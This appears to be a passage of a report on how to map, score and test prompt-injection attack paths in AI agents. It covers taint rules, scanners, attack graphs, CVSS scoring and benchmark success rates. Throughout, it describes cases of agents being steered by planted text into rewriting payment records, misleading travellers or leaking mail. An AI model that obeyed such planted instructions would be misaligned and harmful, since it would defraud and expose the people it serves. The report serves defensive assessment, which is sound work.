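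A stricter reviewer would catch the path by classing the record as sensitive in the first session or as untrustworthy in the second. Meta suggests a way to identify untrustworthy records in its example of an internal coding agent, which filters all data by the lineage of its authors. If the record noted that its account number came from an email, the payment session would have to treat the record as untrustworthy input. But the reviewer would then be tracing taint again, and the rule would lose much of its simplicity.

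Willison soon pointed out another weakness in an addition to *New prompt injection papers*. Meta's diagram labelled the combination of untrustworthy inputs and changing state as safe, but he objected that this pair can do harm even without access to anything private. The Cline agent is close to an example of this. He conceded that making an exception for the pair would make the rule less simple. Meta itself warns that following the rule is not enough, because designs that satisfy it can still fail, for instance when a user confirms a warning without reading it.

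| Design | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | Taint search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub agent that reads public issues and private repositories | Warning | Supervision required | Path found |
| Procurement agent in one session, with no outgoing mail | No warning | Supervision required | Path found |
| Procurement agent split into two sessions | No warning | Depends on how reviewers class the supplier record | Path found through the record |
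| Agent that reads strangers' text and edits a public website | No warning | No warning | Path found if someone has marked the edit as consequential |

The taint search does better in this table because someone has already supplied the right arrows and marks. A reviewer who forgets that payments depend on the supplier record will miss the path with any of the three methods. One practical advantage of the rules is that a developer can apply them in minutes, before the agent exists.

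### Scanning a configuration for toxic flows

Software can draw part of the map. Invariant Labs, which the security company Snyk had recently bought, published a method called toxic flow analysis in July 2025. Snyk's *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) describes two steps. The first builds a graph of the sequences in which an agent might use its tools, and labels each tool by how far to trust it, how sensitive its data is and whether it could send data out. The second finds the sequences that would breach security and scores them. The method can combine the agent's configuration with data from monitoring the agent in use.

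In *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems*, Snyk defines a toxic flow as a sequence that runs from an attacker's instructions to sensitive data and then to a point where the data leaves. None of the tools involved has to be malicious. The procurement payment would not count under this definition. The scanner covers more than the definition does, since a sample result from Snyk includes warnings for both a possible data leak and a destructive action.

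The current version, Snyk's *Agent Scan*, searches a computer for agents' configuration files, connects to the MCP servers listed in them and retrieves the descriptions of the servers' tools. Scanning a configuration is itself risky because it executes the commands in the file, so by default the scanner asks the user before starting each local server.

This approach suits the problem that worried Willison, where a user has combined tools from several sources and no vendor has examined the result. A scan could reveal that the same agent has a tool for reading mail and a tool for editing records. But developers write the tool descriptions, and these seldom cover what the organisation does with the data afterwards. A scanner that reads only the descriptions is therefore unlikely to detect that the manufacturer's payment system takes account numbers from the supplier record. Neither company reported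 in its announcement how many of the warnings proved correct. Invariant Labs calls its method the first principled approach of its kind, but it is a seller and would need such figures to support the claim.

### Testing the paths on the map

A path on a map may be impossible in practice because the software never calls the dangerous function or because a safeguard blocks it. To check for this, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the map to design tests in *AGENTLENS*. Their system is for developers or in-house engineers who have the agent's source code and can run it in a safe environment before release.

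AgentLens first analyses the code and configuration to build a graph of the agent's components, with arrows for calls, data flow and control flow. It then attaches known or suspected weaknesses to the components. Some come from public vulnerability databases, and the rest from an AI coding tool that scans the source code for the risks on OWASP's list for agents. It also attaches the agent's safeguards, such as input checks and requests for human approval, as conditions an attack would have to satisfy or get around. Lv and colleagues call the result an audit knowledge graph.

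The search resembles the one on the procurement agent. Starting from the points where an attacker can supply content, AgentLens follows the arrows towards security-critical operations, such as running a command or querying a database. It drops any path that lies wholly within another, and keeps only one of those that share the same start, end and weaknesses. If time is short, auditors can test the paths in order of a priority score:

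Priority = 0.7 × severity − 0.3 × length

Severity is the sum of the scores for the weaknesses on the path, and length is the number of components. Each is expressed as a fraction of its highest value among the paths. A path with the greatest severity and half the greatest length scores 0.55, while one with half the greatest severity and the greatest length scores 0.05. Lv and colleagues chose the weights for severity and length empirically. The score sets the order for testing paths and does not estimate their likelihood. In their experiments, they tested every path.

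For each path, a language model writes a test input and a scripted conversation of up to five turns that leads the agent through a plausible task to the operation in question. AgentLens then checks whether a security violation occurred, and human experts review the finding.

Lv and colleagues tried this on five open-source coding agents: Aider, MetaGPT, Goose, Cline and Roo-Code. AgentLens marked 535 components as potentially weak, reduced these to 70 paths and confirmed 44 vulnerabilities, 12 of which now have CVE numbers. An audit took about 40 minutes per agent on average. The yield ranged from 8 vulnerabilities on 19 paths in Aider to 12 on 12 in Goose. Goose had 303 of the 535 marked components but only 12 of the 70 paths.

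Comparisons with two other tools suggest that both the map and the tests contribute. On Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, AgentLens confirmed 11 vulnerabilities. AgentFuzz, which generates test inputs but concentrates on flaws that a single prompt can trigger, found 3. Agent Audit, which examines code without running the agent, reported only false alarms, including dummy keys in test files that it flagged as exposed credentials. On Aider, AgentLens found 8 vulnerabilities, Agent Audit found 3 and AgentFuzz found none. AgentLens found fewer vulnerabilities in Aider when Lv and colleagues removed any one of the paths, weaknesses, safeguards or multi-turn conversations. Five repeated runs on a fixed graph each found 7 or 8 vulnerabilities.

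Nobody knows how many flaws the five agents contain, so the 44 found cannot show how many AgentLens missed. To measure that, Lv and colleagues tested it on 20 publicly recorded flaws in OpenClaw, the agent that the altered Cline release installed. AgentLens found 15 and raised no false alarms. Its underlying model, Claude Opus 4.6, found at most two when used alone. AgentLens's results are therefore unlikely to come simply from memorized reports, though Lv and colleagues accept that the model may have seen some of them in training.

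Not every confirmed vulnerability is an attack path from an outsider. Of the 12 with CVE numbers, two start with a request from the agent's own user, and another involves an authorisation code sent unencrypted, with no planted content. In the case that Lv and colleagues describe most fully, a project's documentation file contained an internal network address that Aider should not contact. Two functions in a row failed to check where the address led, and the map joined these weaknesses into one path. But the test script also simulated the user and sent Aider the request to fetch the address. The test shows that a check is missing, but an attacker who controlled only the documentation would still have to get a real user to make or approve that request.

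The hypothetical manufacturer could use AgentLens only if it had its agent's source code, which companies that rent a finished product often lack. Lv and colleagues also caution that their results on coding agents may not apply to other kinds of agents. For a procurement agent, the auditors would have to add the repository and the payment system to the graph, because the attack depends on the arrow between those two systems, which lies outside the agent's code.

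### Enforcing the map while the agent runs

A map made before deployment goes out of date as soon as someone adds a tool. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, instead tracks where data comes from while the agent runs and blocks forbidden flows. Willison wrote in 2025 that CaMeL was an advance after two and a half years of very little progress against prompt injection.

CaMeL divides work among a privileged language model, a quarantined language model and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that executes a plan step by step. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), the privileged model writes the plan from the user's request alone. The quarantined model reads the untrusted data but cannot call tools. The interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks a security policy before every tool call. A planted instruction can still corrupt a value that the quarantined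 model extracts, such as a recipient's address, but the policy can stop that value from reaching a tool where it would do harm.

This is close to Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, except that CaMeL leaves the bookkeeping to code that doesn't follow instructions in emails. CaMeL also recovers the detailed record of where data came from, which is lost in a single model, because its interpreter can mark one value as tainted without marking the rest of the plan.

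Suppose a purchasing clerk asks a CaMeL version of the procurement agent to process the day's supplier mail. The privileged model writes a plan to read each message, extract any new bank details and update the record. The quarantined model reads the attacker's message and returns an account number, which the interpreter labels as coming from an outside email. If company policy requires a clerk to confirm new bank details before the record is changed, the interpreter blocks the unconfirmed edit, however convincing the message was.

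The policy would also hold up a genuine change of bank, so a clerk has to handle both. Another, less visible drawback is that the privileged model plans without seeing the mail, so it may have no plan for a supplier who asks for something unexpected. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stops nearly all attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the data agents use for their tasks, while completing tasks at a "comparable" rate. That is encouraging, but a company deciding whether to use the agent needs a more precise figure, and the completion rate may fall further in jobs where the next step depends on what a message says.

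*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) examines what CaMeL would need for enterprise use. If a sandbox permits outgoing mail, a hijacked agent can put sensitive data in a plausible email, whereas CaMeL can block that email because of where its contents came from. CaMeL also works with models whose internals the company can't inspect. One weakness is its interpreter's Python-like language, which has features that make programs hard to analyse in advance and prevent strong guarantees about where information flows. *Operationalizing CaMeL* proposes building the labels into the language's type system, so that software could reject a forbidden flow before the plan runs.

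It is up to developers to adopt the design, and Willison points out that defences of this kind don't help people who assemble their own agents from ready-made tools. Developers also have to decide across which systems and sessions the labels stay attached to the data. If the contract repository stores an account number without its label, the payment session weeks later will treat the number as the company's own data and allow the payment. To prevent this, the repository must store the label with the number, or the policy must treat every account number in the repository as untrusted until someone has checked it.

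## How do attack graphs and attack trees score a path?

Unlike a simple taint search, an attack graph can represent steps that require several conditions at once. In the procurement example, the attacker gets paid only if the supplier's record contains the false account number and the company owes that supplier money. The graph can also include scores, which help a reviewer who has found twenty paths decide which to close first.

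A reviewer scores a path by combining the scores of its steps, and the result depends heavily on the rule used. The tool ATAG multiplies the scores, while a framework for healthcare assistants uses the score of the hardest step. For the procurement agent, with the same illustrative inputs, the second method gives a score two and a half times as high as the first.

### Deriving paths from facts and rules

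MulVAL, an open-source tool from 2005, builds attack graphs for computer networks from facts and rules written in a simple logic language called Datalog. A fact might record that a web server runs a program with a known flaw. A rule gives a conclusion and the conditions that together make it true. For example, a user can read a file if the user owns the file and its owner has permission to read it. MulVAL applies the rules to the facts, and then to its own conclusions, until nothing new follows. Each node in the graph stands for a single condition rather than the state of the whole network, which keeps the graph much smaller.

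*ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) extended MulVAL to applications in which several agents work together. Its new facts record which agent takes the user's request, which delivers the output, which agents pass data to each other, and which have contact with the internet or a mail server. Other facts record the language model behind each agent, that model's known weaknesses, and missing safeguards, such as a filter on incoming text.

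One of the new rules covers excessive agency, where an agent does more than its job requires. An agent is vulnerable to excessive agency if it has contact with the internet, its model has a recorded weakness to malicious external content, and an agent that passes work to it is vulnerable to prompt injection.

Gandhi and colleagues tried this on a trip planner with three agents. A city selection agent picks the destination and dates out of the user's request, a research agent gathers information from the web, and an itinerary agent writes the plan. In their attack, someone adds to the user's request an instruction to favour a particular travel blog. Hidden text on the blog recommends a dangerous location as a restaurant, and the itinerary sends the traveller there. ATAG derives this path in three steps. The city selection agent is open to prompt injection because nothing filters its input,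 the research agent then meets the conditions for excessive agency, and the itinerary agent passes on the false information.

The other application, an automated email responder, is closer to the procurement agent. An orchestrator assigns work to agents that fetch, categorise, prioritise and answer a user's mail. The attacker's first email gets the system to reply with some of its internal instructions. A second email makes it search the mailbox for confidential messages and send back their senders, subjects and opening words. ATAG's graph ends in data leakage, which requires three earlier conclusions to hold at once.

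However, the email graph begins with the orchestrator, because under the published rules only an agent that takes the user's request can be open to the initial prompt injection. The attacker's text actually arrives in the mail that the fetching agent retrieves. If a developer recorded that the orchestrator filters its input, ATAG could no longer derive any of the steps and the whole path would disappear, even though a filter on the user's requests might never process the mail. MulVAL makes it easy to add rules, but to map the procurement agent, a reviewer would have to notice that a rule for an agent that reads email from strangers is missing, and then write it.

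Gandhi and colleagues report that ATAG captured every attack they demonstrated. They had written the rules for those scenarios, so the result shows that the rules can represent those attacks, but it gives little evidence of whether ATAG would find a path its users had not thought of. AgentLens passed a harder test on the publicly recorded flaws in OpenClaw. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM agents security duality* that research on protecting the model itself is well established, while research on the risks of agents interacting with one another remains largely exploratory.

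A language model could also draw the graph, which would save much of the manual work, but a plausible path may contain a step that cannot happen. *GARAGE* (2026) proposes a way to grade such paths. A path earns up to 60 points for the share of its steps that are valid, and every step from the first broken one onwards scores zero. A five-step path whose third step is the first broken one earns 24 of these 60 points, even if the last two steps are valid on their own. A path can earn another 30 points for sound transitions between steps and lose up to 20 for impossibilities.

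Crossing a trust boundary is one of those impossibilities, and the grader, which is also a language model, deducts 10 points for it. The deduction makes sense when an intruder would need an exploit that the path leaves out. But the procurement agent crosses boundaries with credentials that the company gave it, and the grader would need this information to avoid penalising a correct path.

### Multiplying success rates

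ATAG takes the likelihood of each step from a database that Gandhi and colleagues started for the purpose. The database's 44 records cover 37 versions of language models and come from three papers and the team's own attacks. Records include the attack's success rate where possible. One attack, which plants a malicious file among the documents a model consults, succeeded 64 per cent of the time against a version of Llama 3.

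When several conditions lead into a rule, ATAG multiplies their scores together with the rule's own score. When several rules lead to the same conclusion, it takes the highest score. ATAG uses the final conclusion's score as the path's score and sorts the paths by it.

Multiplying success rates can understate a path's likelihood when branches of the graph split and rejoin, because a shared step may be counted more than once. In the email responder, the final rule requires prompt injection, miscategorised mail and leaked instructions, and the last two depend on the same prompt injection. Tracing the rules back shows that the injection enters the product four times. With an illustrative success rate of 0.5, it would multiply the score by 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. The attacker has to succeed at the injection only once, so the score would be an eighth of what it should be.

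Both applications also use a single model, GPT-4o-mini, for every agent. Wording that deceives one agent probably has a better than average chance of deceiving the next, and simply multiplying the steps' probabilities ignores this. The records apply only to particular model versions, so a company that changes its model needs new records.

ATAG measures an agent's impact by the number of interactions it has with other agents, and multiplies this number by the success rate to get the agent's risk score. Information about connections is available early, and a well-connected agent can spread false data widely. But the number doesn't reflect what the agent does. If an agent that books meeting rooms exchanges data with six others, and an agent that approves payments exchanges data with one, the first gets six times the risk score of the second at equal success rates. The score of a path does not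 include impact, so a path to a misplaced meeting can rank equally with a path to a stolen payment.

Gandhi and colleagues describe the paths in their two applications but do not score them, so the proposed scoring method has no published test. The database record for extracting internal instructions from GPT-4o-mini, a step in the email attack, has no success rate, so at least one input to the scores is missing.

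### An attack-defence tree for a healthcare assistant

An attack-defence tree starts from the attacker's goal and works back through the ways to reach it, with defences attached to individual steps. In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) built such trees for the design of a typical healthcare assistant that uses medical records and outside tools to answer questions from patients and clinicians. The attacker's goal is to interfere with treatment in one tree, to obtain medical records in another, and to cut off access to them in the third.

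The paths in the trees have two stages. The attacker first establishes a precondition, such as control over what reaches the model, and then carries out the attack, such as a prompt injection. If there are alternative preconditions, the attacker needs only one of them.

To score each step, Nagaraja and Bahsi use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard way to rate the severity of software flaws. Part of a CVSS score, called exploitability, measures how easy a flaw is to exploit:

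E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The four factors have fixed values in version 3.1:

| Factor | What it records | Values |
|---|---|---|
| AV (attack vector) | Where the attacker has to be | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| AC (attack complexity) | Whether the attack needs special conditions | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| PR (privileges required) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
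| UI (user interaction) | Whether another person has to do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |

The easiest attack gets the highest possible score, 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. Nagaraja and Bahsi take the settings for each step from a matching published vulnerability, or adapt them from a similar one if none matches. This lets a team score a design before it is built, but the scores depend on how closely flaws in other products resemble the attack steps in the design.

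The tree assigns a set of alternatives their maximum score, because an attacker can choose the easiest. It assigns a set of required steps their minimum score, because the hardest step determines the difficulty. In the prompt injection branch, the attacker can gain control of the input in five ways: by hijacking the user's computer (3.89), hijacking the user's account (2.84), being a malicious user (2.84), intercepting the web session (2.22), or stealing a key (2.07). The maximum is 3.89, and the injection also scores 3.89, so the whole path scores 3.89.

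Impact is scored once, at the goal. Scoring it at each step would count the same harm several times on a long path, and a step shared by two goals would need two scores. Nagaraja and Bahsi rate interference with treatment as having a high impact on data integrity and none on confidentiality or availability, which gives an impact score of 3.60. Adding the exploitability score of 3.89 and rounding up gives 7.5 out of 10.

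Of the 15 paths in the three trees, 13 get this same score of 7.5, one gets 6.5 and one gets 5.9, so a manager could not use the scores to decide which of the 13 to fix first. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute the identical scores to their choice of network-reachable attacks and a single high impact for each goal, and they advise readers to rely on how defences change the scores. The maximum rule must also contribute, because one easy alternative is enough to raise a whole group of preconditions to the top value.

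CVSS also has a Scope setting, which records whether a flaw in one system can affect another. Nagaraja and Bahsi keep it at "unchanged" and leave movement into external systems out of their study. The procurement path consists almost entirely of such movement, so a reviewer could reuse the structure of their trees but would have to reconsider the formula.

### Comparing sets of defences

A defence in this framework changes the settings of a step. For example, stronger login checks raise the privileges an attacker needs. Nagaraja and Bahsi compare several sets of defences against prompt injection and against orchestration errors, where an attacker manipulates the software that assigns tasks. They recalculate the path for each set and give each defence a cost level from 1 to 4, which covers engineering, infrastructure, operations and inconvenience. The table shows the path's exploitability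 score, with the final CVSS-style score in brackets.

| Defences | Prompt injection | Cost levels | Orchestration errors | Cost levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 (7.5) | – | 3.89 (7.5) | – |
| Main preconditions hardened | 2.84 (6.5) | 3 | 2.84 (6.5) | 2–4 |
| All preconditions hardened | 1.62 (5.3) | 2–3 | 1.62 (5.3) | 3–4 |
| Attack step hardened | 2.22 (5.9) | 1–3 | 1.62 (5.3) | 2–4 |
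| Both stages hardened | 1.62 (5.3) | 2–4 | 1.62 (5.3) | 3–4 |

Hardening only the user's computer achieves little against prompt injection, because the attacker can hijack the account instead. Hardening all five preconditions lowers the score to 1.62. Cleaning up and separating the text that reaches the model lowers it to 2.22 without changing the preconditions, and some of those controls are among the cheapest. Once one stage is hard enough, further work on the other does not change the score. Nagaraja and Bahsi consider this useful because it can help a team avoid paying to harden both.

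The costs are harder to use than the scores because they give the range of levels among the controls in a set, not a total. Hardening all the preconditions includes everything in the row above it, yet its cost is listed as 2–3 and the smaller set's as 3. A team with a budget would have to add up the costs of the controls itself.

The order of the rows would also change for the manufacturer. All five preconditions for prompt injection are ways to take over a user's input, but an attacker who writes to the supplier mailbox needs none of them. Multi-factor login and protected laptops would therefore lower the score in the table without making the procurement path any harder to attack.

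Human approval also has surprisingly little effect on the framework's scores. Nagaraja and Bahsi model it as a change in user interaction from "none" to "required", which lowers the score for the injection from 2.22 to 1.62. Combining it with hardened preconditions leaves the path's score unchanged. They still recommend approval as a last resort for high-impact actions. CVSS uses the "required" setting for attacks that need a victim to click on something, whereas an approver is meant to stop the attack. The score falls by the same 27 per cent whether the clerk telephones the supplier or approves everything unread. On the taint map in the previous section, a sound telephone check put the receiving account entirely out of the attacker's reach.

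Logging, alerts and regular key changes don't affect the score, because they don't make a single attack harder to carry out. Nagaraja and Bahsi treat them as complementary measures. This fits the meaning of exploitability, but a company that compared defences only by this score would have no reason to buy a detection system.

### When half a defence counts as a whole one

One rule in the framework gives misleading results. Nagaraja and Bahsi set the next step's attack complexity to low if most of its preconditions have low complexity, and to high if not, including when there is a tie. They reason that preconditions that are hard to establish leave the attacker in a worse position for the next step.

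They illustrate this with two alternative ways in, both of low complexity. The attack that follows is reachable over the network, with low complexity, low privileges required and no user interaction. Its score is:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 ≈ 2.84

The defender now hardens one way in, and the other stays exactly as it was. The result is a tie, so the complexity of the next step becomes high:

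8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.62 × 0.85 ≈ 1.62

The arithmetic is correct, and the settings are those in the paper. But the 43 per cent drop is unjustified, because an attacker who uses the other way in faces the same attack as before, with the same difficulty. The maximum rule assumes that the attacker picks the easiest way in, while the majority rule makes the next step depend on ways in that the attacker didn't pick. The majority rule can even lower the score when a system gains another way in, if the new one is difficult. Nagaraja and Bahsi call their treatment of ties "conservative", although it makes the system look safer.

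The majority rule doesn't change any path score in the table of defences, because another term sets the minimum in each case. It would matter for other combinations of the same controls. Suppose a hospital adopts short-lived login tokens and better protection for users' computers. Intercepting the web session was already of high complexity, so three of the five preconditions now are, and the scores for the injection and the path both fall to 2.22. Without the majority rule, the path would score 2.84, because neither control affects the precondition of a malicious user with an ordinary account, which still has that score.

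A simple fix is to score each route separately, pairing each precondition with the attack as it would be for an attacker who took that route. The tree would then take the minimum within each route and the maximum across routes. In the two-route example, the hardened route could fall to 1.62 while the other kept its old score, and the path would keep that score too. This would preserve Nagaraja and Bahsi's idea that one step can affect the difficulty of the next, but apply it only to an attacker who had taken that step.

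### Product, minimum and the range between

Whether to multiply or take the minimum is easier to judge with probabilities. Suppose that the manufacturer estimates three chances for a typical attempt on its procurement agent, all of them illustrative:

- the agent follows the planted instructions (A): 0.3;
- no check would stop an edit to the bank details (B): 0.5;
- no check would stop the payment (C): 0.8.

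The attacker gets the money only if all three hold.

| Method | Calculation | Chance of losing the payment |
|---|---|---|
| Product, assuming independence | 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 | 0.12 |
| Minimum, or weakest-link rule | The smallest of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Fréchet bounds, with dependence unknown | From max(0, 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.8 − 2) to the smallest of the three | 0 to 0.3 |

In 100 hypothetical attempts, the agent follows the instructions in 30, the edit would pass in 50, and the payment would pass in 80. If these conditions are independent, the edit would pass in half of the 30, which leaves 15, and the payment would pass in 80 per cent of those, which leaves 12.

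The conditions may instead overlap completely. For example, the attacker may write at the end of the quarter, when the agent has the most mail to process and the staff are too busy to check anything. All 30 attempts that deceive the agent could then also pass both checks, and the attacker would succeed 30 times. The attacker cannot succeed more often than that, because the agent follows the instructions only 30 times.

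At the other extreme, perhaps only very explicit instructions get the agent to act, and those same instructions alert whoever checks the records. The 30 attempts that deceive the agent and the 50 that would pass the edit total only 80 of the 100, so they might not overlap at all, in which case the attacker would never succeed.

These limits are the Fréchet bounds, which hold however the events depend on each other. For n events with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance that all happen is at least max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) and at most the smallest of the probabilities. The minimum rule therefore gives the worst case that the estimates allow, which is reasonable for a cautious reviewer. The product of the probabilities lies within the bounds, and the true chance may be higher or lower than the product.

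For alternative routes, by contrast, taking the maximum gives the lowest possible chance of success. If an attacker can try two routes, each with a 0.3 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is between 0.3 and 0.6, or 0.51 if the routes are independent. The maximum, 0.3, is right for an attacker who makes a single attempt by the best route, but too low for one who tries both. A tree that used the maximum probability for alternatives and the minimum for required steps would mix lower and upper bounds, so its result would not be a reliable bound in either direction.

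The exact rule for required steps is also a product, but of conditional probabilities:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

The bar means "given that", so each factor is the chance that a step works once all the earlier ones have worked. Suppose an agent that accepts the planted instructions also writes a convincing reason for the change into the record, so that the edit passes 90% of the time and the payment then passes 95% of the time. The chance of losing the payment is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.26, more than twice the 0.12 for independent steps. The 0.12 would be exact if 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 were already conditional estimates.

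Separate reviews usually produce the wrong kind of estimate because they don't assume that the earlier steps have succeeded. Using the payments team's 1 in 100 as the last factor gives 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0015. But if the record already contains a false account number, that factor should be close to 1 and the result nearly 0.15, about a hundred times higher.

A team can obtain conditional estimates by testing each step from the state the previous one left, or by running the whole path and counting how often it ends in a payment. The measured success rates for agents in the next section are useful here only if the tests resemble the path being scored.

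### Why a CVSS score is not a probability

CVSS calculates exploitability by multiplying four numbers below 1 and a constant. The group that maintains CVSS sorted real vulnerabilities into severity levels and then adjusted the formula until its scores agreed with those levels to within half a point. The factor for high complexity is 0.44 because that value fits the experts' ratings, and nobody counted how many attacks succeed under difficult conditions. Nothing in CVSS therefore supports dividing exploitability by its maximum of 3.89 and treating the result as a likelihood, which would give a step that scores 2.22 a 57 per cent chance of success.

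A defence that raises attack complexity from low to high always cuts the exploitability score by 43 per cent, whether it stops nearly every attack or only the least skilled. Adding a second such defence does not lower the score further. The final score also adds impact to exploitability, whereas expected loss would multiply them. With an impact of 3.60, even the hardest attack that CVSS can describe scores 3.8, but a control that made an attack impossible should reduce the expected loss from that path to zero.

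The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) publishes CVSS scores for almost all known vulnerabilities, but its *Vulnerability Metrics* states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". According to the specification by FIRST, the non-profit that owns CVSS, the base score represents qualities of a vulnerability that stay constant over time and across users' environments. The score therefore cannot rise when criminals begin to use a flaw, or fall when a particular company installs a defence. Nagaraja and Bahsi go beyond the standard by using exploitability to estimate the likelihood of a path, although they describe their scores as mainly a tool for ranking and comparison. AIVSS, which adapts CVSS to AI agents, also produces severity scores.

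FIRST also developed the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), whose score is a probability. SANS, a security training organisation, explains that EPSS estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a published vulnerability within 30 days. It uses a machine-learning model that takes in about 1,400 signals, updated daily. Empirical Security (2026) released the fifth version of EPSS in May 2026.

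EPSS could inform the estimate for a step that exploits a flaw with a CVE number, such as the one in Cursor's allowlist, but it measures how likely attackers are to use the flaw somewhere, not whether they would succeed against a particular company. It doesn't cover the steps in the procurement path, because they exploit no published flaw. A supplier mailbox that accepts mail from anyone has no CVE number, and neither does a payment system that takes account numbers from a record the agent can edit.

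## How likely is an attack to succeed, on the test evidence?

The likelihood of an attack path depends on how often someone attempts it, how often an attempt steers the agent, and how often a steered agent completes the rest of the path. In the procurement example, the illustrative chances are 0.3 that an attempt steers the agent and 0.4 that the remaining steps then work, so a single attempt has a 0.12 chance of succeeding. To get a likelihood for the coming year, the manufacturer also has to estimate the number of attempts.

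Most published tests measure the second and third quantities together. They can't measure the first, because the researchers make the attempts themselves.

### What counts as a success

Several of these tests build on *AgentDojo* (2024), a public benchmark released with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. Each case pairs a user's ordinary request with an injection task, the action the attacker wants the agent to take. The four simulated environments cover office work, banking, travel and team chat. The attacker's text sits where outside data would naturally appear, such as the body of an email (*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, 2026). When the agent stops, a program checks whether it carried out the injection task, for example by sending an email or transferring money.

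An attack counts as a success only if the agent follows the planted text and completes the task. AgentDojo also runs each injection task as a plain request from the user, which helps to separate these two steps. Suppose an agent completes a transfer in 80 of 100 runs when its user asks for it, and in 24 of 100 when planted text does. If the agent is equally competent in both cases, it must have followed the text in about 30 runs, since 80% of 30 is 24. It failed to complete the transfer in about six of those runs, and a more capable model that was just as easy to steer would complete some of them.

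In January 2025, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, used AgentDojo to test an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It added injection tasks with worse consequences, such as running a program from an untrusted address or sending all of a user's cloud files to a stranger. In one set of five tasks, attacks succeeded 57 per cent of the time on average, but rates varied widely between tasks. The longest task required the agent to email the user's five largest files to a stranger, delete the originals and the sent message, and then send the user a ransom demand. Without a record of where each run stopped, a low success rate on a task like this may mean either that the agent resisted or that it obeyed and then failed halfway.

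### Attackers who adapt

Attacks tailored to CAISI's agent succeeded far more often than existing ones. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then used a random sample of the office tasks to develop new attacks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time on office tasks they had held back. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know the details of a company's set-up.

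*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and some against users who try to extract harmful content. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new tests used attacks that repeatedly propose text, score the results and revise the best versions. These attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences.

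Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, change the prompt so that the user's request stands out from outside text. They held the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks to as low as 1 per cent, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95 per cent of the time against both. Against MetaSecAlign, which trains the model on examples of attacks, the success rate rose from 2 per cent with the fixed attacks to 96 per cent with the adaptive search. Of four filters that screen text for injections, three let the adaptive attack through more than 90 per cent of the time and the fourth let it through 71 per cent of the time. Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with over 500 participants. In a selected subset of cases, the automated search succeeded 69 per cent of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded in every case.

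These attackers had ample computing power, and when they attacked a filter they could see its confidence score after each try. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether a defence can be broken at all, not how much effort it takes, so a rate of 95 per cent does not mean that 95 out of 100 hostile emails would work. Someone who writes to the manufacturer's supplier address gets no score back, although a determined attacker could rehearse on another copy of the same product. All 12 defences are meant to make a model resist or notice hostile text. Unlike CaMeL, none of them limits where outside data may flow, so the results don't settle how well CaMeL's design would hold up.

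### Two public competitions

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, ran a public contest from 8 March to 6 April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 participants attacked 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. They made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 (about 3.4 per cent) succeeded.

The success rates in the paper are much higher, at 12.7 per cent overall and 27.1 per cent for indirect prompt injection. These are shares of user sessions, and one session could contain several attempts, so 27.1 per cent probably overstates the chance that a single planted message works. The contest counted both forbidden actions and forbidden text, such as a scam, as successes. Indirect injections aimed only at forbidden actions succeeded in 36.8 per cent of sessions.

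Gray Swan then selected 4,700 of the submitted attacks as a benchmark and tried them on 19 models. With one attempt, models broke their rules in 20 to 60 per cent of the scenarios, and with ten attempts most models approached 100 per cent. Because these attacks had worked before, the rates apply better to an attacker with proven methods than to one who improvises.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a later contest that dealt only with indirect injection. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts (3.2 per cent) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI, which helped to analyse the data, found that attacks developed against the more robust models often worked on the less robust ones, but not the other way round.

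### Results for newer models

The success rate of attacks on a model can change tenfold depending on which attacks are used. In that contest, 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but "very strong" attacks in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against it 4.7 per cent of the time on the first attempt, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

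Developers also publish attack success rates in system cards, the documents that report their tests of a new model. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 gives results on a benchmark that the company built with Gray Swan, the two government institutes and other developers. The benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models. Against Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0 per cent of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1 and 20.0 per cent. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards but tested the others through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards.

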